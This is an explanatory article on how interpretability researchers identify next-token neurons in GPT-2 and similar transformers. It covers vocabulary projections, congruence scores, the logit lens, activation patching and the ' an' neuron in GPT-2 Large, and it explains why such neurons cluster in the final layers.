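# Next-token neurons in transformer MLP layers: how they are identified and why they cluster in the final layers

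## How a neuron in GPT-2 reaches the output vocabulary

A next-token neuron is a unit in a language model that raises the score of one particular next word, or of a few closely related ones, whenever it activates. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts, look for these neurons in transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For example, GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a neuron that raises the score of the word "an". Most neurons are harder to describe. Many respond to several unrelated things, and much of their influence on the output passes through other parts of the network. With a next-token neuron, researchers can read some of that influence from the model's weights before the model has processed any text.

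Researchers have found next-token neurons mainly towards the end of the network, and they still partly disagree about why. To follow the debate, readers need to know how a neuron inside the network can favour a word. GPT-2 is a good example because many of the early studies used it and its neurons are simpler than those of most newer models.

### Tokens and the residual stream

GPT-2 reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), built this vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer units. The plain version wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces. As a result,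 a word's token normally includes the space before it. Because " an" and "an" are different tokens, quotation marks from here on include any leading space.

At every position, GPT-2 outputs the probability that each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. It first replaces each input token with a learned vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Each layer contains two such parts, an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block copies information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP block works on each position separately.

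Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, emphasise that the residual stream is a sum. At any depth, it consists of the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, and it does no processing of its own. A block's output stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it, so a vector added in the tenth layer can reach the output unaltered.

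Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes, now called Small, Medium, Large and XL. Each MLP's hidden layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives the neuron counts below.

| Model | Layers | Dimensions of the residual stream | MLP neurons per layer | MLP neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
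| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

By convention, researchers number the layers from 0, so the last of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers is layer 35. The " an" neuron, neuron 892 of layer 31, is in the 32nd layer.

### What one neuron reads and writes

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of an MLP block as

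MLP(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream at one position after a LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. GPT-2 has one LayerNorm before every block and one more after the last layer.

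The formula looks like a single operation on a large matrix, but it splits cleanly into neurons. In GPT-2 Large, W_in has 5,120 rows of 1,280 numbers, and each row holds the input weights of one neuron. The dot product of that row with x measures how far the stream points in the neuron's preferred direction. The neuron adds its own bias to the result and passes it through σ, the GELU function, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Large positive inputs come out almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. The output never drops below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can push hard in one direction only. (Many newer models use a gated MLP, where this restriction disappears.)

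The resulting number is the neuron's activation, a. The matching column of W_out holds its output weights, w, a vector of 1,280 numbers. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, and the block's output is the sum of 5,120 such products plus the fixed vector b_out. The neuron's contribution varies in length from text to text but keeps the same direction, except when the activation dips slightly below zero and reverses it. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another, so it is reasonable to study them one at a time.

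### From output weights to logits

After the last layer, the model applies the final LayerNorm and takes the dot product of the result with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit, or score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these values.

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which save parameters by using the same vector to represent a token at the input and to score it at the output. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, such a model can reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". But with tied embeddings, it must give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because a dot product is the same in both orders. GPT-2's layers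 therefore have to turn a vector that represents the current token into one that points towards the next.

How much of that work does a single neuron do? Call the final residual stream x and split it into the neuron's contribution and everything else, r:

x = r + a·w

Write m(x) for the average of the entries of x, s for their standard deviation, and g and b for the final LayerNorm's gain and bias. If e_t is the model's original unembedding vector for token t, the logit of that token is

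logit of t = ⟨e_t, g⊙(x − m(x))/s + b⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The LayerNorm gain g multiplies the entries of the stream before the dot product with the unembedding vector e_t. Multiplying the entries of e_t by g instead gives the same dot product, so one can define a new unembedding vector u_t = g⊙e_t and drop the gain from the LayerNorm. Researchers call this folding. The bias b contributes a fixed number to each token's logit, which no neuron can alter. GPT-2 also uses e_t as the token's input embedding, which u_t no longer equals, so a neuron's score can differ somewhat depending on whether it is computed with the raw embedding or the folded vector.

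Subtracting the average is a linear step, so it applies to r and to a·w separately. If the neuron adds the same amount to every entry of the stream, the LayerNorm takes that amount straight out again. Gurnee and colleagues remove this useless component from the output weights in advance, by subtracting from w the average of its entries. With w prepared in this way, the neuron's share of the logit is

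a·⟨w, u_t⟩ / s

Only s still causes trouble, because it depends on the whole stream and hence on the neuron too. The usual move is to treat s as fixed at whatever value it has on the text in question. It is then one positive number that applies to all tokens alike, and a choice of units sets it to 1. What remains is the direct effect of the neuron on token t:

a·⟨w, u_t⟩

The dot product ⟨w, u_t⟩ depends only on the model's weights. *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, the 2023 post that describes the " an" neuron, named this product congruence. Calculating it for all 50,257 tokens gives the neuron's vocabulary projection, a list of how strongly its output weights promote or suppress each token.

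### A worked example, and why the average matters

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of 1,280 and there were no LayerNorm. The neuron's output weights are w = (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors are (1.5, 0.5) for " an" and (0.5, 1) for " a". The neuron's congruence with " an" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and with " a" it is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the neuron fires with an activation of 2, the logit of " an" rises by 7 and the logit of " a" by 4.

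The neuron raises both logits, but it raises the logit for " an" by 3 more than the logit for " a". Under softmax, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the odds of " an" over " a" grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. If " a" had been eighteen times as likely as " an" before, " an" would now be slightly more likely.

A different neuron, with output weights (1, 2), has a congruence of 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 with " an" and 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 with " a". At an activation of 2, it raises both logits by 5, so the odds between the two words stay the same, even though the neuron would look like a fairly strong " an" neuron from its " an" score alone.

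The remedy is to centre the unembedding vectors by subtracting their average from each u_t. This shifts all logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. If these two tokens were the entire vocabulary, the average would be (1, 0.75). The first neuron's centred scores would be 0.75 for " an" and −0.75 for " a", which at an activation of 2 gives the same gap of 3 as before. The second neuron would score zero on both. GPT-2's average is over 50,257 tokens, and if their vectors share a component, a neuron that writes along it will have large raw dot products with nearly every token.

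Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to measure how specific a neuron is. They divide out the lengths of the vectors and compute the variance of the neuron's scores across the vocabulary. Low variance means the neuron shifts all the logits by nearly the same amount, whether that amount is large or small.

### The logit lens

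Because the residual stream is additive, it can also be read at intermediate layers with the logit lens. This method applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the residual stream after, say, layer 20, which gives provisional next-token probabilities. Repeating this after every layer shows where a prediction forms. If the logit of " an" jumps from one layer to the next, the attention and MLP blocks in between must have produced the jump, apart from any effect of the change in s. The logit lens applies the output step to the state of the stream for a particular text, whereas a vocabulary projection applies it to a neuron's fixed weights.

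Both readings assume that a direction representing a token at the end of the network also represents it in earlier layers, which the architecture does not guarantee. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of language model. Even where it seems to work, the results are hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The logit lens works better on GPT-2, but the assumption is still less reliable in layers farther from the output, which is one reason to be careful with high scores in early layers.

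### What a weight score leaves out

Computing congruence for every neuron and every token takes one matrix multiplication per layer and requires no text or experiments. It therefore doesn't account for how often a neuron fires, what later layers do with its output, or changes in the LayerNorm scale.

A neuron's direct effect on a logit is its congruence multiplied by its activation. A neuron with a congruence of 1 and an activation of 10 changes a logit as much as one with a congruence of 10 and an activation of 1, and a neuron that never fires has no effect. The neurons that look most interpretable often fire rarely. Gurnee and colleagues trace neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained copies of GPT-2, and find that these typically have a large negative input bias, which keeps them inactive most of the time. The output weights also don't show whether a neuron fires in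 contexts where the token it favours is likely to come next, so one has to run the model on text to find out.

Later layers read everything the neuron adds to the stream. Another neuron may respond to the vector a·w by writing its opposite, which cancels the push towards " an" before the stream reaches the output. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* lists this among the reasons why a neuron's congruence with a token may not match how well it predicts that token. The vector may also set off computations that favour different tokens. Neurons in layer 35 of GPT-2 Large avoid this problem because no block follows them. A neuron in layer 5 has thirty layers above it, so its direct effect may be a small part of what it does.

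A larger scale s shrinks all the gaps between logits by the same factor. If s doubles, the gap of 3 in the example above becomes 1.5, and a factor of 20 in the odds becomes a factor of about 4.5. Some neurons seem to work mainly by changing s. In the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, yet its effect varied less across the logits than any other neuron's. Judged by its vocabulary projection alone, it would look unimportant. But when they forced its activation up, s rose sharply and the probabilities spread out over more tokens, while the ranking of the tokens hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, because entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

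Stolfo and colleagues tested how often treating s as constant gives misleading results in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's prediction error, first letting s respond and then holding it at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed greatly for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the measurement with s fixed captured only a small fraction of the full effect. Treating s as constant is therefore safe for an ordinary last-layer neuron, but not for a small group recognisable by large output weights and a nearly flat vocabulary projection. A next-token neuron has the opposite profile, with one or a few tokens far above the rest, so for these neurons the score's more serious omission is the effect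 of later layers.

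## The first vocabulary readings of MLP weights

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether neurons in feed-forward layers (another name for MLP blocks) fire just before the token they favour appears. They found the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, read a prediction off its output weights, and checked whether that prediction was the next word of the text. The prediction sometimes matched in the upper layers but almost never in the lower ones.

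### Keys and values

A key-value memory is a lookup table that allows partial matches. It stores pairs of vectors, compares an input x with all the keys, and returns a sum of the values in which better-matching keys count for more. If the keys are the rows of a matrix K and the values the rows of a matrix V, a neural memory of this kind computes

softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

while an MLP block, with its biases left out, computes

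f(x·Kᵀ)·V

The only difference is that softmax makes the weights add up to 1, whereas the MLP's activation function f does not. So a neuron's input weights are a key, its output weights are the matching value, and its activation measures how well the key fits the text. The comparison predates the 2020 paper. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses it. Geva and colleagues added an examination of what the keys and values contain.

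They used a 16-layer model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total, and its activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its vocabulary consists of about 268,000 whole words, so each token is a word. Its layers are numbered from 1 to 16.

To find a neuron's trigger texts, the researchers cut every sentence of the training data after each word, so that "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They ranked these beginnings by how strongly each activated the neuron. Graduate students in natural language processing read the top 25 for each of 160 neurons, ten per layer, and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average.

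In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were superficial. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds to texts that end in "substitutes". Shared topics were more common from layer 10 upwards, and a neuron in layer 16 responds to passages about television shows whatever their last word. The threshold of three texts out of 25 was low, and only one person judged each neuron, but a test without human judges gave a consistent result. The researchers deleted a word from the trigger texts of 1,600 neurons and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last word changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

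### Matching the value to the next word

In the main test, Geva and colleagues took the dot product of each neuron's output weights with every word's output vector and kept the highest-scoring word. They compared it with the word that came next in the neuron's strongest trigger text. The agreement rate is the share of neurons in a layer for which the two words match.

The rate is close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then starts to rise at layer 11 and quickly reaches 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A word drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time, but this baseline is too low because some words are far more common than others. A neuron that always favoured "the" would match much more often by chance. The lower layers are a fairer comparison, since the same test with the same vocabulary produced almost no matches there.

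The test is also strict because it counts only an exact match with one text. When the researchers instead measured the actual next word's position in the neuron's ranking, it rose gradually through the layers.

They then asked whether the weights alone could identify the predictive neurons. Applying softmax to a neuron's scores gives a probability for each word, and neurons that put more probability on their top word agreed with their trigger texts more often. Of the 100 neurons with the highest top probability in the whole model, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the favoured word came next in at least one of the 50 strongest trigger texts. The results for individual neurons varied widely:

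| Layer | Neuron | Favoured word | Share of the top 50 trigger texts that continue with it | End of one such text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 881 | part | 92% | "owing in large" |
| 16 | 2070 | line | 84% | "with one ship of the" |
| 15 | 222 | each | 68% | "when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 16 | 752 | played | 16% | "girlfriend of a depressed man (" |
| 12 | 3186 | jail | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in" |

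The first three neurons are next-token neurons, though they were not called that. "Jail" followed only two of its neuron's 50 trigger texts, so a neuron whose projection peaks sharply at a word does not necessarily predict that word.

The near-zero rates in the lower layers are harder to interpret. These neurons may not predict the next word, or they may predict it but represent words by different directions from those the output step uses, a problem that also affects the logit lens. Geva and colleagues call their assumption of a common space naive and suggest the second explanation, but their data are consistent with both.

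Even in the upper layers, a single neuron seldom determines what its layer predicts. On a typical text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active. When the researchers projected each layer's whole MLP output onto the vocabulary, the top word differed from every individual neuron's top word in at least 68% of cases. When a neuron's top word did match, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

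They also noticed that when an MLP block changed the top word in the residual stream, the new top word was rarely the block's own top word. They conjectured that the block might act as a veto, lowering the current top word's score enough for another word to replace it.

### One update per neuron

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested that conjecture by treating the MLP's output as a set of separate updates, one per neuron. They called each neuron's contribution to the residual stream, its activation a times its output weights w, a sub-update. They split a sub-update's effect on each token into a static score, the dot product later named congruence, and a dynamic coefficient, a. Their calculation leaves out the final LayerNorm. When they applied LayerNorm to the output weights of GPT-2's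 neurons before projecting them, each neuron's top 30 tokens still overlapped with the original list by 64.5% on average.

They studied GPT-2 Small and the same Wikipedia model, which they called WikiLM. They randomly sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2. Graduate students looked at each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and marked every pattern that covered at least four of them. Patterns could be based on meaning, such as mammals, or grammar, such as past-tense verbs. WikiLM had a separate category for names because its vocabulary contains so many. In GPT-2, the students found a neuron for food and drink ("drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda") and another for relative pronouns ("which", "whose", "whom").

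The results are shares of top tokens, and they don't reveal what share of the neurons carries a concept:

| What the students read | WikiLM | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for neurons and whole outputs exclude patterns of punctuation and very common words. For an average GPT-2 neuron, about 11 of the top 30 tokens fitted some pattern. People also found patterns in the random vectors, though in WikiLM these were all names. The low figures for whole MLP outputs are a good reason to look at neurons one by one, since adding thousands of sub-updates together hides most of the structure.

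Patterns appeared at every depth, covering 20% to 65% of the top tokens in GPT-2's layers and 40% to 70% in WikiLM's. This is compatible with the 2020 result, where agreement was confined to the upper layers, because the two tests measure different things. A layer 3 neuron's projection may be a readable list of animals even if the neuron doesn't fire where an animal comes next. The 2022 annotation used no trigger texts, so it can't show what a neuron predicts.

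### Promotion or elimination?

To test the veto idea, Geva and colleagues ran WikiLM and GPT-2 Medium on 2,000 Wikipedia examples and recorded the top-ranked token before and after each MLP block. They compared events in which the model's eventual prediction moved into first place and stayed there with events in which the top-ranked token dropped in the ranking. For each event, they took the ten neurons with the largest sub-updates in the layer and measured how much each one raised or lowered the token's score.

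In GPT-2 Medium, tokens that rose to first place received an average score of 1.3 per neuron, or about 13 from the ten neurons together. Their highest score from a single neuron averaged 8.5 and their lowest −4.9. Tokens that lost first place had an average score of 0.1, with extremes of 4.0 and −3.6 that nearly balanced, whereas their scores should have been clearly negative if the MLP worked by veto. WikiLM showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. So a leading token usually lost its place because other tokens overtook it, and the researchers concluded that MLP blocks work mainly by promoting tokens.

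The evidence is weaker for the end of the network. The test of rising tokens left out the last layer, where many predictions settle. In a separate count on 10,000 examples, GPT-2 Medium's final prediction moved into first place for good in the last layer 34% of the time and in one of the last three layers 58%. Also, the ten largest sub-updates typically make up only about 5% of the combined size of all sub-updates in a layer, so many small negative contributions would have gone unnoticed.

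The researchers found strong negative scores for the leading token in the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium and the last three of WikiLM. They attributed the extreme scores to under 2% of the neurons, some of which promote rare tokens in the upper layers. Later work on GPT-2 Medium and Pythia found that late layers also contain neurons specialised in suppression.

An intervention gave the vocabulary readings some causal support. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens looked harmless, such as "safe" or "thanks", and held their activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce abusive text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though predictions on ordinary text became somewhat worse. When the researchers instead used an automatic toxicity score to choose ten neurons, the share fell only to 52.7%. A readable list of top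 tokens can therefore be a useful guide to what a neuron does, but the mere absence of offensive words from the list is a poor guide.

### Projecting every parameter

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from output weights to all of a transformer's weights, including attention and the MLP's input weights. Input weights are harder to interpret this way because they only read from the residual stream, so the meaning of a list of tokens is less obvious.

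Let h be the residual stream, k a neuron's input weights, and E the matrix whose columns are the unembedding vectors. If E′ is a matrix for which EE′ is the identity, then

h·k = (hE)·(E′k)

The first factor is a logit-lens reading of the stream, with one number per token. If those numbers are meaningful, the second factor should be a list of the tokens the neuron responds to.

Like the logit lens, the argument depends on the residual stream representing tokens by the same directions in every layer. It also leaves out biases, and it leaves out LayerNorm on the assumption that normalisation changes only a vector's length. Dividing by the standard deviation does change only the length, but LayerNorm's centring and gain can also change the direction. The output step must also be linear, as it is in GPT-2 but not in BERT.

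Dar and colleagues replaced E′ with the transpose of E, although this is not an exact inverse. People can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the exact inverse spreads its information over too many tokens. When the researchers kept only the top 1,000 entries of each projection for pairs of random vectors, the shortened lists reproduced the original dot products with a similarity of 0.83 using the transpose, compared with 0.10 using the exact inverse. The transpose is also easy to interpret in GPT-2, where tied embeddings make each score the dot product of the neuron's input weights with a token's input embedding.

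These assumptions have some support, but it is uneven. In GPT-2 Medium, a neuron's input and output weights share more top tokens than randomly paired weights do, but only about 5% of neurons have an overlap of at least 15% in their top 100. Neuron 400 of layer 21, counting from 0, has months at the top of both lists. Dar and colleagues also searched for neurons by topic. They averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches", and the neuron whose output weights best matched the average had "hours", "miles" and "pounds" among its top tokens.

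The weights of two BERT models with different random starting points matched up layer by layer after being projected onto the vocabulary, but the matching looked random without projection. This suggests that the vocabulary gives different models a common frame of reference. In a second experiment, the researchers used the vocabulary to pass GPT-2 Medium's internal states to the last layers of a GPT-2 Small trained to classify film reviews. Only three of 11 attempts did clearly better than chance, with about 70% accuracy against a baseline of 50%.

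When Dar and colleagues projected the changes that this training had made to GPT-2 Small, they found words such as "amazing" and "incompetence" in the changes to the MLP's input weights and to most of the attention weights, but not in those to the MLP's output weights.

### A concept or a single token

Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that neurons represent general concepts rather than favouring specific tokens, but their annotation could hardly have identified neurons that favour one token. A pattern had to cover four tokens, so a neuron that strongly promoted only one would have counted as having no concept. The students also saw a ranking of tokens, which doesn't show how much more strongly a neuron promotes the first token than the second.

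A neuron that promotes a whole category affects prediction differently from one that promotes a single token. Suppose a neuron has a congruence of 2 with each of the twelve months and 0 with everything else. At an activation of 2, it raises the logit of every month by 4, which multiplies the odds of any month against any non-month token by e⁴, or about 55. This narrows the prediction to the months, but the odds of " July" against " June" don't change, so some other part of the network has to choose the month. A second neuron has a congruence of 2 with " July" alone. At the same activation, it selects " July" by multiplying its odds by about 55 against all other tokens, including " June".

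Some neurons fall between these cases. One of the ten in the toxicity experiment has "thank", "THANK", "Thank", "thanks" and "apologies" among its top tokens. It would count as a concept neuron because several tokens fit the pattern, but most of them are forms of "thank". GPT-2 has separate tokens for such variants, so even a neuron specific to one word may promote several tokens.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, regard most neurons as mixtures of several concepts and use kurtosis, rather than human readers, to find the exceptions. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it is high when a few tokens have extreme scores while the rest stay near the average. They compared neurons that an earlier study had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had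 a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. But both the " July" neuron and the month neuron above would have very high kurtosis in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Telling them apart requires comparing the top token's score with the runner-up's.

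## The neuron that predicts "an" in GPT-2 Large

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo made this comparison between the top token and the runner-up in GPT-2 Large in 2023, after first asking how the model chooses between " a" and " an". The right article depends on the first sound of the next word, but GPT-2 has to output the article before that word. They began the work at a 48-hour hackathon and published it as *We found an neuron in GPT-2*. When a reader asked whether they had picked this task from many similar ones because it gave a neat result, they answered that it was the first thing they had tried.

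### Apples, pears and lemons

The researchers first needed a prompt after which " an" is the most likely token, which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and switched to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which GPT-2 Large gives " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, other continuations, such as "picked up", are more likely.

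Newer models similar in size to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, have the same difficulty. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". Larger models got more of the "an" cases right, and the model with 14 billion parameters got over 80% of them right. Since " a" is much more common than " an", a model that can't predict the noun does best by predicting " a".

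Miller and Neo applied the logit lens to their prompt and plotted the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after every layer. Over the first 30 layers, the difference moved towards " a". They suspect that these layers mostly establish that an article comes next, which favours the more common one. After the MLP of layer 31, the difference jumped towards " an". A reader estimated from the chart that the layer adds about 1.5 to the difference, which multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by about 4.5.

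### Patching a layer, then a neuron

A layer that pushed towards " an" on every text would produce the same jump, so the jump doesn't show that layer 31 responds to the apple. Miller and Neo therefore wrote a second prompt with a lemon tree in place of the apple tree, for which GPT-2 Large favours " a". They compared the two prompts by activation patching, which saves the activations from one prompt, runs the model on the other, and replaces one activation with its saved value. Later layers then compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

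If D is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the effect of a patch is

share recovered = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)

A value of 1 means the patch restores the whole difference between the prompts, 0 means it changes nothing, and a negative value means it pushes the model further towards " a".

Layer 26 stood out among the attention blocks. Miller and Neo think this is where information about the apple reaches the position of " picked", from which the model predicts the article. Layers 0 and 31 stood out among the MLP blocks. The MLP of layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, perhaps because it works as an extension of the embedding, so Miller and Neo set it aside. Patching the MLP of layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference.

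They then patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%.

Neuron 892 alone can recover more than its whole layer because restoring the layer also restores the other 5,119 neurons, whose combined effect can be negative. If neuron 892 adds 50 points and the whole layer adds 49, the others together subtract about 1. They may still be active, since some could add 10 points while others subtract 11. This arithmetic is approximate because later layers and the final LayerNorm don't respond in exact proportion to what a layer adds.

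Patching layer 31 recovers only half the difference, even though the logit lens shows a large jump there. Miller and Neo weren't sure why, but they suggested that a later MLP, for example in layer 33, may raise " a" in the lemon run whether or not layer 31 has been patched. The two methods also measure different things, since the logit lens compares the stream before and after a layer on one prompt, while patching compares two prompts. After the patch, the stream still contains everything the other layers wrote in response to the lemon prompt.

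Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was one of the judges of Neo's hackathon entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, found the patching result the most convincing evidence and the rest weaker. He had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before and was surprised that it worked. He objected to another experiment in the entry, which reversed the sign of the neuron's activation and was described as ablation. GELU never produces strongly negative values, so the reversal puts the neuron in a state that doesn't occur in normal use and may do more damage than removing the neuron would. Nanda recommended replacing the activation with its average or with a value from a random text.

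Other tasks are harder to attribute to one neuron. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2 completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Patching most neurons had almost no effect on this task either, but the task relied on several important neurons, none of which was sufficient alone. A neuron's activation only scales its vocabulary projection, so the same neuron can't favour years above 32 on one text and only years above 80 on another. Choosing between " a" and " an" is simpler because a neuron only has to raise the probability of " an" or leave it unchanged.

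### Ten million tokens of text

One pair of prompts can't establish what a neuron does in general, so Miller and Neo looked at neuron 892's activations on other texts. Neuroscope, an online tool built by Nanda, lists the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron in GPT-2. In the texts listed for neuron 892, its activation peaks on tokens just before " an".

Because twenty texts might not be representative, Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. They grouped all positions by the neuron's activation and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each group. The share rose with the activation, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The trend was somewhat noisy, which they took as a sign that other parts of the model also contribute to predicting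 " an".

GPT-2 Large made " an" its top prediction only 1,500 times, although " an" occurred 12,000 times in the texts. Miller and Neo describe this as systematic under-prediction, but the model's probabilities for " an" could still be correct. Suppose an article is certain to come next in a thousand places, and the model correctly gives " an" a 20% chance in each. " An" will then occur about 200 times but never be the top prediction, because another article is always more likely.

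### Congruence and the " though" neuron

To explain how neuron 892 influences the prediction, Miller and Neo calculated its congruence with each token, which is the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding. Nanda had suggested this calculation in his comments on the hackathon entry.

Neuron 892 has far higher congruence with " an" than with random tokens such as " any" and " had". Only a few tokens in the whole vocabulary stand out, led by " an", " An" and "An", while "an" without a space scores considerably lower. The neuron also promotes " Ancients", which can't be used as an article, so the group seems to depend on spelling more than on grammar. The extra tokens do little harm in practice, perhaps because " An" and "An" are much rarer than " an".

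Miller and Neo also compared all the model's neurons by their congruence with the token " an". Neuron 892 scored well above the rest, though a few others had fairly high congruence and may account for some of the " an" predictions that neuron 892 doesn't.

They then tried to find similar neurons using only the weights. For each token, they found the neuron with the highest congruence and measured its lead over the second-best neuron. A large lead should mean that the model relies on that neuron whenever it predicts the token. They found neuron 1921 of layer 28 this way, which is highly congruent with " though".

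On the 10 million tokens, the relation between this neuron's activation and the prediction of " though" was much messier than for " an". The neuron also promotes " however", so the test counted a failure whenever the neuron fired and the model predicted " however". The search had checked whether other neurons promote " though", but not whether neuron 1921 promotes other tokens.

Miller and Neo therefore required exclusivity in both directions. They kept only pairs in which the neuron is the most congruent one for the token and the token is the most congruent one for the neuron. They scored each remaining pair by multiplying two leads:

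score = (lead over the neuron's second-best token) × (lead over the token's second-best neuron)

Some invented numbers show what this changes:

| Congruence | " though" | " however" | "i" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The first search picks neuron A for " though" because A beats the next neuron by 7, while C leads by 6 on "i". The second search also compares each neuron's scores across its row, then multiplies the two margins. A's score for " though" is 1 above its score for " however", which gives 1 × 7 = 7. C's score for "i" is 7 above its score for the next token, which gives 7 × 6 = 42. Neuron B is excluded because its highest-scoring token is " however", for which A scores higher.

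The highest-scoring neuron-token pair in GPT-2 Large was neuron 4142 of layer 33 with the token "i". Miller and Neo plotted activation against top predictions for the five best pairs and found a strong relation in each. One of the five pairs was neuron 4549 of layer 34 with "an" without a leading space, which is a different case from neuron 892.

The method's five successes were all at the very top of the ranking, so they are weak evidence that it works further down. Miller and Neo wrote that they didn't know whether congruence measures how much a neuron predicts a token. Attention heads may predict the token instead, or several less congruent neurons may do so together. A neuron may also raise the logits of other tokens indirectly, so that the favoured token's logit rises but its probability doesn't.

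### A neuron that matches too many tokens

The search for each token's most congruent neuron also unexpectedly turned up neuron 3354 of layer 35, which has very high congruence with a collection of odd tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, and researchers had already noticed that they behave strangely. Neuron 3354's connection with such tokens is less special than it first appeared, because Miller and Neo found some of them near the top of many other neurons' lists too. They tentatively attributed this to hubness.

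In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. Rumbelow and Watkins describe something similar in the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. When they clustered the tokens, the same few were repeatedly the closest to the cluster centres, and these were also the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

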